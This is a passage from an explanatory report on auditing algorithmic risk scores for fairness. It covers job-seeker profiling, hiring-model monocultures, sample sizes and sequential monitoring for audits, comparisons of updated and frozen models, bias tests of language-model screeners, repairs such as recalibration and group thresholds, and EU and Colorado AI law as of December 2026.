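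An auditor who checked only error rates and predictive parity would approve all three arrangements. To tell them apart, the auditor also needs to know what a favorable decision is worth in each group, and how many people complied before the institution began classifying them.

The paper is purely theoretical and does not recommend unequal stakes, though it notes that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already work this way. Its analysis applies to choices people can still make, such as how to report their taxes, but not to past convictions or medical diagnoses such as Ruth's diabetes, which changing the stakes cannot alter.

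### Judging job-seeker profiling by later unemployment

Public employment services in several countries predict which newly unemployed people will remain out of work for a long time, but they use these predictions differently. In Flanders, caseworkers contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's employment service proposed to concentrate its support on people with middling prospects, because it thought programs would do little for people whose prospects were very good or very bad. Austria's model also included an "obligation to care" factor that lowered the predicted job prospects of women only. A service that withheld help from people with poor prospects could therefore penalize women again for the care they provide.

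Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, argue that fairness here should depend on who remains unemployed, not on how the predictions are distributed. They show how to calculate a group's expected rate of long-term unemployment before launch. For each kind of person in the group and each program, they multiply three numbers: the long-term unemployment rate of similar people who had that program, the share of the group made up of that kind of person, and the share of those people who would get the program under the new policy. They then add up the results.

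Suppose 40% of unemployed women have little work experience. Of these women, 60% remain unemployed without training and 45% with it. The other women get no training, and 30% of them remain unemployed. If nobody gets training, the overall rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%. If a new policy trains half of the inexperienced women, their rate falls to 52.5% and the overall rate to 39%. The expected gender gap is the difference between this overall rate and the rate calculated the same way for men.

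Like weighting, the forecast requires complete records, and it needs past results for every kind of person who would get a program. The mix of people who become unemployed and the effect of each program also have to stay the same. The last condition would fail if a course mainly helped its graduates take jobs from other applicants, since training everyone would then achieve little.

Zezulka and Genin applied the method to Swiss records from 2003. They first used a doubly robust method to estimate how much each program would help each person. Vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programs raised it by two to three. They then simulated several policies for 32,148 people. In the original data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. The table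 shows the results when the highest-risk people chose first and each got the most effective program that still had places.

| Program places | Risk scores | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | No fairness rule | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| As in 2003 | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times as many | No fairness rule | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

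The fairness rule made the gap larger. Without it, the model predicted higher risks for women, and its predictions were roughly calibrated for both sexes. The rule lowered women's predicted risks toward men's, so fewer women got priority for effective courses. Requiring demographic parity in the predictions had a similar effect.

The Austrian approach was no more efficient than the Flemish one. Both reduced long-term unemployment to 38.6% overall, but the Austrian approach left a slightly larger gender gap of 3.4 points. Matching people to the most effective program made more difference, lowering long-term unemployment by another 1.5 points compared with assigning programs at random, or by 3.7 points with five times as many places.

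The simulation uses data on real people and their unemployment, but no service tried these policies. It also assumes that caseworkers can identify the best program for each person, and it leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated effects. Zezulka and Genin recommend that services assign some program places at random so that they can check the forecasts after launch.

### Repeated rejection by similar models

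A single refusal does less harm if the next institution may decide differently. When many institutions buy similar models, they may all refuse the same person. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied this with data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants using online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

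For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, it does not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and employers typically reject these people without a human review. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can affect many applications. In addition, 42 of its models screen applicants for more than one employer.

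Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. If each position's applicants had been rejected independently at a rate of 41.8%, only about 0.02% would have been rejected for all ten. The true benchmark is higher because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. In an earlier study they used for comparison, researchers sent 83,000 applications to large US companies, and the rate of repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce.

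Some of the excess might have occurred even without shared software, because an applicant poorly suited to most of the jobs would fail many independent screenings too. The earlier study sent invented applications, which probably varied less in quality than real ones, so its results are an imperfect comparison. To check whether people had applied for the wrong jobs, Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have been recommended for at least one position. But to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, applicants would have to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

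The study also found racial differences that do not show up in the overall figures. US guidelines treat a hiring process as having an adverse impact on a group if its selection rate is less than 80% of that of the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which is above the 80% threshold. But the guidelines apply to each job separately. About 11% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so the pattern among the rest is unknown.

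Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. Suppose three people apply for two jobs. One applicant will be left without a job whether the employers use one ranking or two, and if the rankings are random, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of missing out. Even under a shared ranking, the runner-up can still be hired, because the top candidate takes only one of the jobs. A shared algorithm can change who misses out, but whether it makes the exclusion of a whole racial group more likely depends on how biased the available algorithms are. They add that bias may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many.

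Their argument is theoretical and assumes that algorithms rank all candidates and make the final choice. The pymetrics models only recommend people, using a fixed cutoff. Still, employers who reject one applicant presumably hire another, so repeated rejection may redistribute unemployment without increasing it. The harm then depends on whether the same people stay out of work for long periods. The pymetrics data can't show this, because they record who was recommended, not who got a job. An auditor would need to link them to employment records and compare, within each racial group, people who were rejected repeatedly with similar people who weren't.

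The argument is weaker for loans and tenancies that depend on a fixed minimum score, since refusing one person doesn't necessarily create a place for another. Suppose five lenders each refuse 40% of applicants. All five will refuse about 1% of applicants if their decisions are independent, but 40% if they share a model and a cutoff.

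## Judging whether a measured change is real

In the health board's baseline, 100 of the 200 patients with thin records who scored 50% had an emergency admission. If the nurse visits start late and 112 of the next 200 such patients are admitted in the meantime, the rate rises from 50% to 56%. But a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time even if nobody's risk had changed.

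### How many people an audit needs

Before collecting data, an auditor should work out how many people it would take to detect a change that matters. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and should detect the change 80% of the time when it is real (80% power). For a rate that moves from p₁ to p₂, the number of people needed in each period is about

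n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 people in each period. A rise half as large, from 20% to 22.5%, would take about 4,200.

A fairness audit often also has to show that one group's rate rose by more than another's. This comparison uses four rates, and each adds its own uncertainty. If the second group stays at 20%, the sum in brackets grows to 0.6675, and the audit needs about 2,100 people per group and period, or 8,400 in total. Showing a rise in one group alone takes 2,180.

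With 200 patients in each period, the health board could reliably detect only a change of about 14 percentage points or more, such as a rise from 50% to 64%. It could combine two years of data to detect smaller changes, but it would then learn of any harm later.

Detecting a change in error rates takes even more people, because a true positive rate depends only on those who had the outcome. To detect a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 75%, the board would need about 1,090 admitted patients in each period. If 18% of patients are admitted, the board would have to score about 6,100 patients in each period.

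Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit may find no disparity because the system is fair, because the audit tested the wrong variables, or because it included too few people to detect a disparity. The audit's output looks the same in all three cases. In their simulated health data, a gap's size relative to the smallest detectable gap was a better guide to statistical significance than its raw size. Auditors should therefore report the smallest detectable change beside every result.

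### Why small groups seem to have large gaps

Small groups can also produce gaps that do not exist. Many audits report the absolute gap between two groups, ignoring which group has the higher rate. When the true gap is zero, chance pushes the measured gap above zero in some samples and below it in others, and these errors cancel out on average. Once the auditor drops the minus signs, they no longer cancel. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, calculated the effect for two groups that both have a true rate of 50%:

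| People in the smaller group | People in the larger group | Average absolute gap measured |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 400 | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 2,000 | 2.0 points |

If an institution audited 500 people from the smaller group one year and 25 the next, and the sample from the larger group shrank in proportion, the expected absolute gap would more than quadruple even if the model treated people exactly as before. Always subtracting group B's rate from group A's, and keeping the sign, removes this bias.

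The problem is worse when an audit reports the gap between the highest and lowest of many groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested models on COMPAS, a widely used set of criminal justice records. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With one person in a group, an error rate can only be 0% or 100%. One model had an equalized odds gap of 100 percentage points, the largest possible, which fell to 29.6 points when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people. But leaving these groups out does not show that the model treats them fairly. The auditor should list them as unresolved and combine several years of their data.

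Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at the 0.25% level. This makes real changes harder to detect, which is a good reason to choose the most important groups in advance.

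### Checking repeatedly without raising false alarms

An auditor who tests the same group every month has many chances to get a false positive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which the true effect was zero and applied an ordinary 5% test after every tenth respondent, starting at 100. By 2,500 respondents, about 35% of the simulations had produced a false positive. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness because they are valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any such test will raise a false alarm if someone repeats it for long enough.

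Sequential monitoring allows repeated checks, and one kind, called anytime-valid testing, works like a bet. Suppose an auditor expects 30% of a group to be admitted to hospital and fears that the rate is now 40%. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1. Each patient who is admitted multiplies it by 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, and each patient who isn't multiplies it by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. If the rate is still 30%, the expected amount stays the same after each patient, because 0.3 × 1.33 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 1. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches £20 to one in 20, no matter how often the auditor looks. If the rate is 40%, the money reaches £20 after roughly 140 patients on average. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses the same principle to compare groups.

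With 20 groups, the auditor would run a separate bet for each and raise the alarm at £400 instead of £20. A single bet on everyone together would need less evidence, but it could miss a change in one group. Farran's monitor, which tracks calibration, took much longer to detect drift that affected only part of the data.

A monitor can also be built to ignore irrelevant changes. In a recession, defaults rise at every credit score, which would set off an ordinary calibration alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor that takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests only whether they fall on the loans the model rated risky. A lender with a fixed cutoff would still have to track the overall default rate.

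An older method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small excesses until they become too large to ignore. Narla applies it to the gap between groups in the share of people who receive a given prediction, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The tolerated gap is 10 percentage points, plus one point of slack for noise. The running total after month t is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gapₜ − 11),

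and the alarm sounds when it passes 10. A gap of 15 points adds four points each month, so the total is 4, then 8, then 12, and the alarm sounds in the third month. Narla tested this rule only on simulated drift.

The alarm level should come from a calculation made before anyone sees the new data:

1. Choose the smallest change that would do serious harm, and decide how often a false alarm would be acceptable.
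2. Simulate thousands of histories in which nothing changes, using the baseline rates and the expected size of each group.
3. Set the alarm at a level that few of these histories cross, such as 5% over the planned monitoring period.
4. Simulate the harmful change and measure how long the alarm takes. If it takes too long, collect more data or accept more false alarms.
5. Write the level into the baseline, along with who must respond to an alarm and how soon.

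The auditor can set the average time until a false alarm instead of a false alarm probability, as *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes. With 20 groups, an average of 100 months per group means a false alarm in some group about every five months. The calculation also has to use local data. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, false alarms depended much more on the particular set of patients than on the disease, so an alarm level tuned on one set did not work reliably on another.

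### Late outcomes and redefined groups

A measured change can also come from a change in the records, which a larger sample will not fix. Suppose 20% of group B have an emergency admission every year, spread evenly over the months, but their local hospital starts to send its records three months late. An auditor who counts the year's admissions 12 months after scoring will miss the last quarter of them and find a rate of 15%. B's risk will seem to have fallen, or the nurses will seem to have done well. The auditor should wait equally long after scoring in every period and check with each hospital that its records are complete.

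Redefining a group can have a similar effect. Suppose B has 1,000 patients, of whom 250 are admitted. A new registration form then adds a category for people of mixed heritage, and 200 of B's patients move to it, including 90 who were admitted. B's admission rate drops from 25% to 20%, though nobody's health has changed. To catch this, the practice can ask one year's patients to answer both versions of the question and calculate the rates under each.

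### Comparing an updated model with a frozen copy

Model updates are harder to judge because the population usually changes in the same period, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the two effects. An institution can separate them by keeping a frozen copy of the old model and running it on the new cases. Suppose the gap in true positive rates between two groups was 6 points before an update and is 9 points a year later. If the old model has a gap of 11 points on the new year's cases, the population change added 5 points and the update removed 2.

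Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied clinical models over time in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. Ceross and Zhu report that they found updating could narrow the gaps between groups, widen them or leave them unchanged. Ceross and Zhu themselves study how reliably an audit can tell which of these has happened. In each reporting period, the updated model and the frozen one score the same new cases, none of which the developers used for training or for deciding when to update. The auditor subtracts the frozen model's absolute gap from the updated model's and averages the difference over all periods. A negative average means updating reduced the gap.

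They ran this audit on simulated data, where they could calculate the true answer. They used 20 update histories, each with ten reporting periods of 1,250 cases, and repeated the audit 100 times on each history. They classified a change as an increase or a reduction only if its whole 95% interval lay more than half a percentage point from zero. They could also classify the change as within this margin, and all other results were inconclusive.

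They then changed how the interval was calculated. Both main methods use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit's own data and recalculates the estimate each time. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of those results. The basic method flips that interval around the original estimate. For example, if the estimate is 2 and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3, the basic interval runs from 1 to 4. The two are equally wide, but only the second clears the half-point margin. A third method uses the basic interval with smaller resamples. For true positive rates, the 2,000 audits came out as follows:

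| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Share of conclusions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

Switching from the percentile method to the basic one produced almost five times as many correct conclusions and 14 times as many wrong ones. Of the 43 wrong conclusions, 13 were that the gap had shrunk when it had not. An institution that wants good news about its update could therefore try several methods and publish the one that gives a firm answer. To prevent this, the auditor should commit to a method and a margin before seeing the results, and test the method on simulated data that resemble the real audit.

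The percentile method is not always safer, either. In another simulated setting, updating raised the gap by 5 points, and the percentile interval contained the true increase in only 12% of audits, although it never indicated a change in the wrong direction. Coverage was low because the bias in absolute gaps inflated the frozen model's gap more than the updated model's.

Even with 12,500 cases per audit, the percentile method was inconclusive 96% of the time. Many audits of updates will be inconclusive if they are honestly reported, and an institution should not present such a result as evidence that nothing is wrong.

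A narrower gap can also hide harm. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and frozen models that predicted employment from US census records. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted the same predictions to represent the population, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points. An audit report should therefore state whom the figures represent and give each group's own rates under both models.

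### When unequal performance is not unfair

A real gap in performance between groups does not necessarily show that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ.

| Group | People scoring 10% | People scoring 50% | True positive rate | False positive rate |
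|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 250/300 = 83% | 250/700 = 36% |
| B | 900 | 100 | 50/140 = 36% | 50/860 = 6% |

The model identifies 83% of future admissions in A and only 36% in B, even though people at the same risk get the same score and the practice treats people with the same score alike. The rates differ because a larger share of B's admissions come from its many low-risk people. If B's population aged until its scores were distributed like A's, B's true positive rate would rise to 83%, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

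Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to test whether a group's mix of recorded characteristics explains why a model performs differently for that group. The auditor reweights the whole population to match the group's mix, then compares the model's performance there with its performance in the group. If the two match, the mix explains the gap. If they differ, people with the same characteristics may have different outcomes in different groups, and a model that ignores group membership may be misjudging some of them. In US census data, the mix explained much of the racial difference in how well models predicted income, but generally not the difference in how well they predicted enrollment in public health insurance.

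Equal performance can mislead as well. The hospital cost algorithm was about equally accurate at predicting costs for Black and White patients, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Missing people can also distort the comparison. Suppose 100 people in B score 30% and 30 of them are admitted, but half of the 70 who stay well move away and drop out of the records. The data will then contain 30 admissions among 65 people, or 46%, and a perfectly calibrated score will seem much too low. If the developers raise B's scores to fit, the model will look equally well calibrated in both groups while overestimating B's risk. The auditor cannot detect this from the records alone and has to find out why people are missing.

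A model that predicts badly for everyone can still pass the controlled comparison. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction serves the institution's fairness goals, but whether it does depends on how the institution's decisions affect people. They recommend using the comparison alongside ordinary group-by-group results.

### Language models as screeners and judges

Some institutions now ask a language model to rate applicants directly. An auditor can test such a model by sending it applications that are identical except for the name, but the result may depend on the test's design. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help under names that suggested different races and genders. The models favored ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some minority groups when they ranked several together. When the models divided $10,000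 among applicants, the racial gap was $36 if only the names differed and $121 if the applicants' situations also differed, which made the test less obvious.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models in September 2026 to check whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They did not find it, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, so the study shows that the layout of a test can matter about as much as demographics, but not that it matters more.

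When the researchers compared the same applications, changing the wording of the instructions had an effect of only 0.01 points on a five-point scale. The change had at first seemed to turn a neutral result into a 0.32-point penalty for Black applicants, but the Black names in that part of the test had been attached to weaker applications. An auditor should therefore rotate every name through every application and every position in the list.

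The models always gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or in the race suggested by the name. Such a test can't reveal a preference, and the models usually described it as a bias test when asked. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on lists of applications that varied in quality. They also planted artificial disparities to see whether their method would find them. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Auditors of ordinary risk scores can test their own methods the same way, by planting a change in their data.

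Updates can reverse the direction of a language model's bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a phone screening, using 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. An employer that relied on a 2023 audit of GPT-3.5-turbo would have been wrong about both later models.

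Any updated model needs a new baseline. After an update to Ruth's score, a score of 30% may describe different patients, and a different share of each group may cross the threshold. The practice should score the same patients with both versions, record new figures for each group and reset its monitors. It should also keep the original baseline to catch changes that build up over several updates. If each of five updates widens a gap by 0.4 points, none exceeds a 0.5-point margin, but together they widen the gap by two points.

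When a language model judges another system's work, the judge can change too, so a fall in scores may mean that the work has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because these "anchors" never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors, the method detected a switch to a newer Gemini model as the judge in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 trials on each dataset.

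## Correcting a change in meaning, and who is responsible for it

Recalibration is usually the easiest repair, because an analyst can do it without hiring staff or persuading the people who use the scores. But it only corrects the fault where people with a given score have become more or less likely to have the outcome.

| What the audit found | Repair | Main cost | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
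| The risk at a given score has changed | Recalibrate | Waiting for enough outcomes in each group | Calibration on new cases, and who crossed the threshold |
| Decisions have altered the recorded outcomes | Predict untreated risk | A holdout, or strong assumptions about who got treated | The new scores against a later holdout |
| The threshold or recommendation is at fault | Change the rule | More places, or places taken from other people | Who gained and lost the action in each group |
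| Officials treat equal scores differently | Change guidance, review or staffing | Staff time | Decisions at equal scores, within and between officials |
| The action works badly for one group | Change the action | Depends on the obstacle, such as the price of interpreters | The effect in each group |
| The score no longer supports its use | Restrict the use or withdraw the model | Losing whatever the score did well | Decisions and outcomes under the replacement |

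### How repairs can misfire

At the invented lender, borrowers with student loans and a score of 680 now default at a rate of 8% instead of 5%. With 3,000 such borrowers, the margin of error on the new rate is about one percentage point. With only 100, the margin would exceed five points, and recalibrating might replace a good estimate with a worse one. The change may also be temporary. A lender that recalibrated to the low default rates of early pandemic relief would have underestimated risk once the relief ended. A new estimate can also move people across a fixed threshold. If the lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 6%, it would reject all 3,000 borrowers after recalibrating, including the 2,760 who would not have defaulted.

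Recalibrating a model to outcomes that treatment has already improved is worse, because it can take care away from patients whom the care is helping, as happened to group A. A model that predicts risk without treatment avoids this error, but someone may later mistake its correct scores for wrong ones. For example, if nurse visits halve admissions, only 15% of the visited patients with a correct score of 30% will go to hospital, and a newly hired analyst may lower the scores to match. The software should therefore show beside each score whether it means risk with or without treatment.

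A new rule can itself create a gap, as Kentucky's recommendation against money bail did. An institution that changes a threshold should therefore review officials' decisions within weeks, without waiting for outcomes.

Many institutions add a human review when discretion is the problem. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and compares them with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Green argues that these policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposes instead that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before they adopt it.

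Some reviewers catch errors, as hotline staff in Allegheny County did when their software displayed wrong scores. An institution can test its reviewers by giving them invented files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many of the errors they catch. It should also find out where the gap arises. If doctors cancel more visits for patients with thin records because they know those patients less well, a longer first appointment may help. If the gap exists because one strict practice has most of the new patients, advising every doctor to treat patients equally will do little to narrow it.

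Sometimes the score, the rule and the officials are all fine, but the action works less well for one group. In the earlier example, visits to 200 people in each group prevented 30 admissions in A but only 10 in B, perhaps because of a language barrier. Giving all 400 visits to A would prevent 60 admissions if they worked equally well for the rest of that group. Hiring interpreters would let B keep its visits, and would also prevent 60 admissions in total if it made the visits work as well in B as in A. A model trained only to find the patients who benefit most would recommend giving the visits to A.

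Restricting or withdrawing a score is the right repair when no interpretation of it supports the decision, as when a landlord uses a credit score that does not predict missed rent. The replacement may be worse, however. Doctors who go back to choosing patients for visits from memory may favor the ones they see often. Old scores can also remain in pop-ups and spreadsheets, so the institution has to delete them. A partial restriction may be enough. The health board could keep using the score for patients with full records and have a nurse telephone the others.

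### Separate calibration and thresholds for each group

If the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, an institution could recalibrate the score separately for each group or give each group its own threshold. Both methods can lead to the same decisions. Suppose borrowers without student loans have a 5% default rate at a score of 680, and those with student loans reach that rate only at 710. A lender that recalibrates the score for both groups and refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 5% is in effect applying cutoffs of 680 and 710 to the original score.

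The argument for including sex in a risk score is that it makes the score more accurate. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, and some women will stay in jail because of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk tool that used gender, partly because using it made the tool more accurate.

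One objection to calibrating scores separately by group is that it treats people differently because of a group they did not choose, and the group's higher risk may itself result from discrimination. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, calibrating rearrest scores by race builds that difference into every Black defendant's score. The method also requires knowing everyone's group at the time of the decision, which is difficult when someone has mixed heritage or their group was left blank.

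Separate thresholds are harder to defend when their purpose is to equalize error rates. In the earlier example, the model identified 83% of future admissions in group A and 36% in group B, because more of B's admissions came from low-risk people. To reach 83% in B, the practice would have to visit about 667 people in B with a 10% risk, while visiting nobody in A with that risk. B's false positive rate would then rise to 76%, more than twice A's.

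When places are scarce, separate thresholds can have a more reasonable purpose. Suppose the health board can visit only 100 people, and a visit halves the risk of admission. Visiting 100 patients with full records who score 70% would prevent 35 admissions. Giving half of the places to patients with thin records who score 50% would prevent 30. The board might accept five more admissions so that new patients are not shut out, but it should say so openly.

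In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard a promotion test because its results differed by race without strong evidence that using the test would have been illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex, so separate cutoffs for those groups would also be very hard to defend in lending.

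An institution should therefore look first for a repair that applies to everyone. If the board has enough nurses, lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% for all patients restores the visits for those with thin records. For the hospital cost algorithm, one such repair was to predict illness instead of cost. Calibrating the scores separately for each group would have done little, because the cost predictions were already about equally accurate for both groups.

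### When post-processing narrows a gap

Post-processing changes how a model's scores become predictions without changing the model. Narla tested a widely available tool that does this by choosing thresholds for each group. The evaluation covered 21 combinations of a model and a dataset, from seven sources in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The table shows the results of using the tool to pursue demographic parity.

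| Gap between groups beforehand | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 percentage points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The largest reductions came from data on law students, where one model's racial gap in predicted bar passage fell from 35.1 points to 3.0. Five of the 14 combinations in the top row use this one dataset, so the evidence for large gaps is less varied than it looks. Where the gap started small, it rose in three cases, by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. But when the tool was set to equalize error rates for one model of farm loans, the gap rose from 7.3 points to 17.7.

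The five failures in the top row seem to be measurement problems. Four disappear when Narla leaves out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The fifth involved a model that had fitted its training records perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records worked badly for new people. They widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, but thresholds chosen on separate records reduced it to 0.7. An institution should therefore set thresholds on records that the model has not seen, and judge the result on groups that are large enough.

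Narrowing the gap between groups can still produce a bad result. One lending model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After post-processing, it flagged both about equally often, but the share flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the rise may have come from the tool's settings, which also changed the relative weight of false alarms and missed defaults, and the study's results can't separate this effect from that of equalizing the groups. If a lender refused everyone flagged, many more borrowers at every income level would be denied loans.

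The tool also sometimes picks at random between two thresholds, so two people in the same group with the same score can get different predictions. Narla discovered this when identical runs gave different results. A refused applicant might reasonably object to the randomness.

After the repair, nine of the 21 combinations still had a gap above 10 points, the limit Narla used for monitoring. The institution should therefore restart its monitoring on the day of the repair. It also has to measure effects on people separately, because Narla's tests used existing datasets and nobody received a loan or a refusal as a result.

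### What the developer and the deployer each know

The developer of a score knows how the model works, what data went into it and what changed in each version. The deployer, the institution that uses the score, knows the threshold, the overrides and what happened to people afterwards. Neither can explain a change in the score's meaning without the other. A vendor whose score seems to overestimate risk cannot tell whether nurses prevented the admissions it predicted, and a hospital may not know that an update altered the scores.

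Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose a similar division of duties. Providers should disclose whom they supply and study how their design choices affect fairness. Deployers should share information about their users and test for unfairness, because they are closest to the people affected. Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. They are writing about general-purpose AI, and its providers often cannot foresee how it will be used. The provider of a bail or credit score knows what the score is for, and so has less excuse for leaving fairness to the deployer.

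A contract can require the developer to report each update, the dates of the training data and the treatment people received in those years, and require the deployer to send a table of scores, decisions and outcomes for each group and period. Someone also has to be responsible for changes that neither side would normally report. For example, the developer had no reason to know that the manager had raised the visit threshold to 60%, and the patients who lost visits had no way to find out.

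### What the law requires in December 2026

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, will require providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The EU has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring.

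The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a score like Ruth's, because the logs could be deleted before anyone knew whether the patients had been admitted.

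Under the European Union's amending regulation, systems of a type already on the market before the deadline stay exempt while their design is unchanged, although the original Act set a final deadline in 2030 for those meant for public authorities. A new threshold or a new habit among officials may change what a score means without changing the system's design. The regulation also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but does not require them to look for bias. They may not pass these data to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. A deployer would therefore have to send the developer anonymous totals instead of individual records, and may need to ask people for their ethnicity again to check whether the correction has lasted.

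Nobody can measure compliance yet because the duties have not begun. The technical standards meant to help companies comply are also late. Standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Colorado has moved away from requiring companies to assess their systems. Its 2024 law included risk-management and impact-assessment duties, which businesses criticized as too broad, Lathrop GPM reports. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it applies to decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential government services.

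Colorado law requires developers to describe a system's intended uses and limitations, explain how to monitor it, and notify deployers of material updates, including changes to default settings. Deployers must keep records for three years. When a system materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role to that person within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The law does not require anyone to compare scores, decisions or outcomes between groups. Most of it also does not apply to hospitals covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, so if Ruth's hospital were in Colorado, she would get little more than a general notice that it uses such technology.

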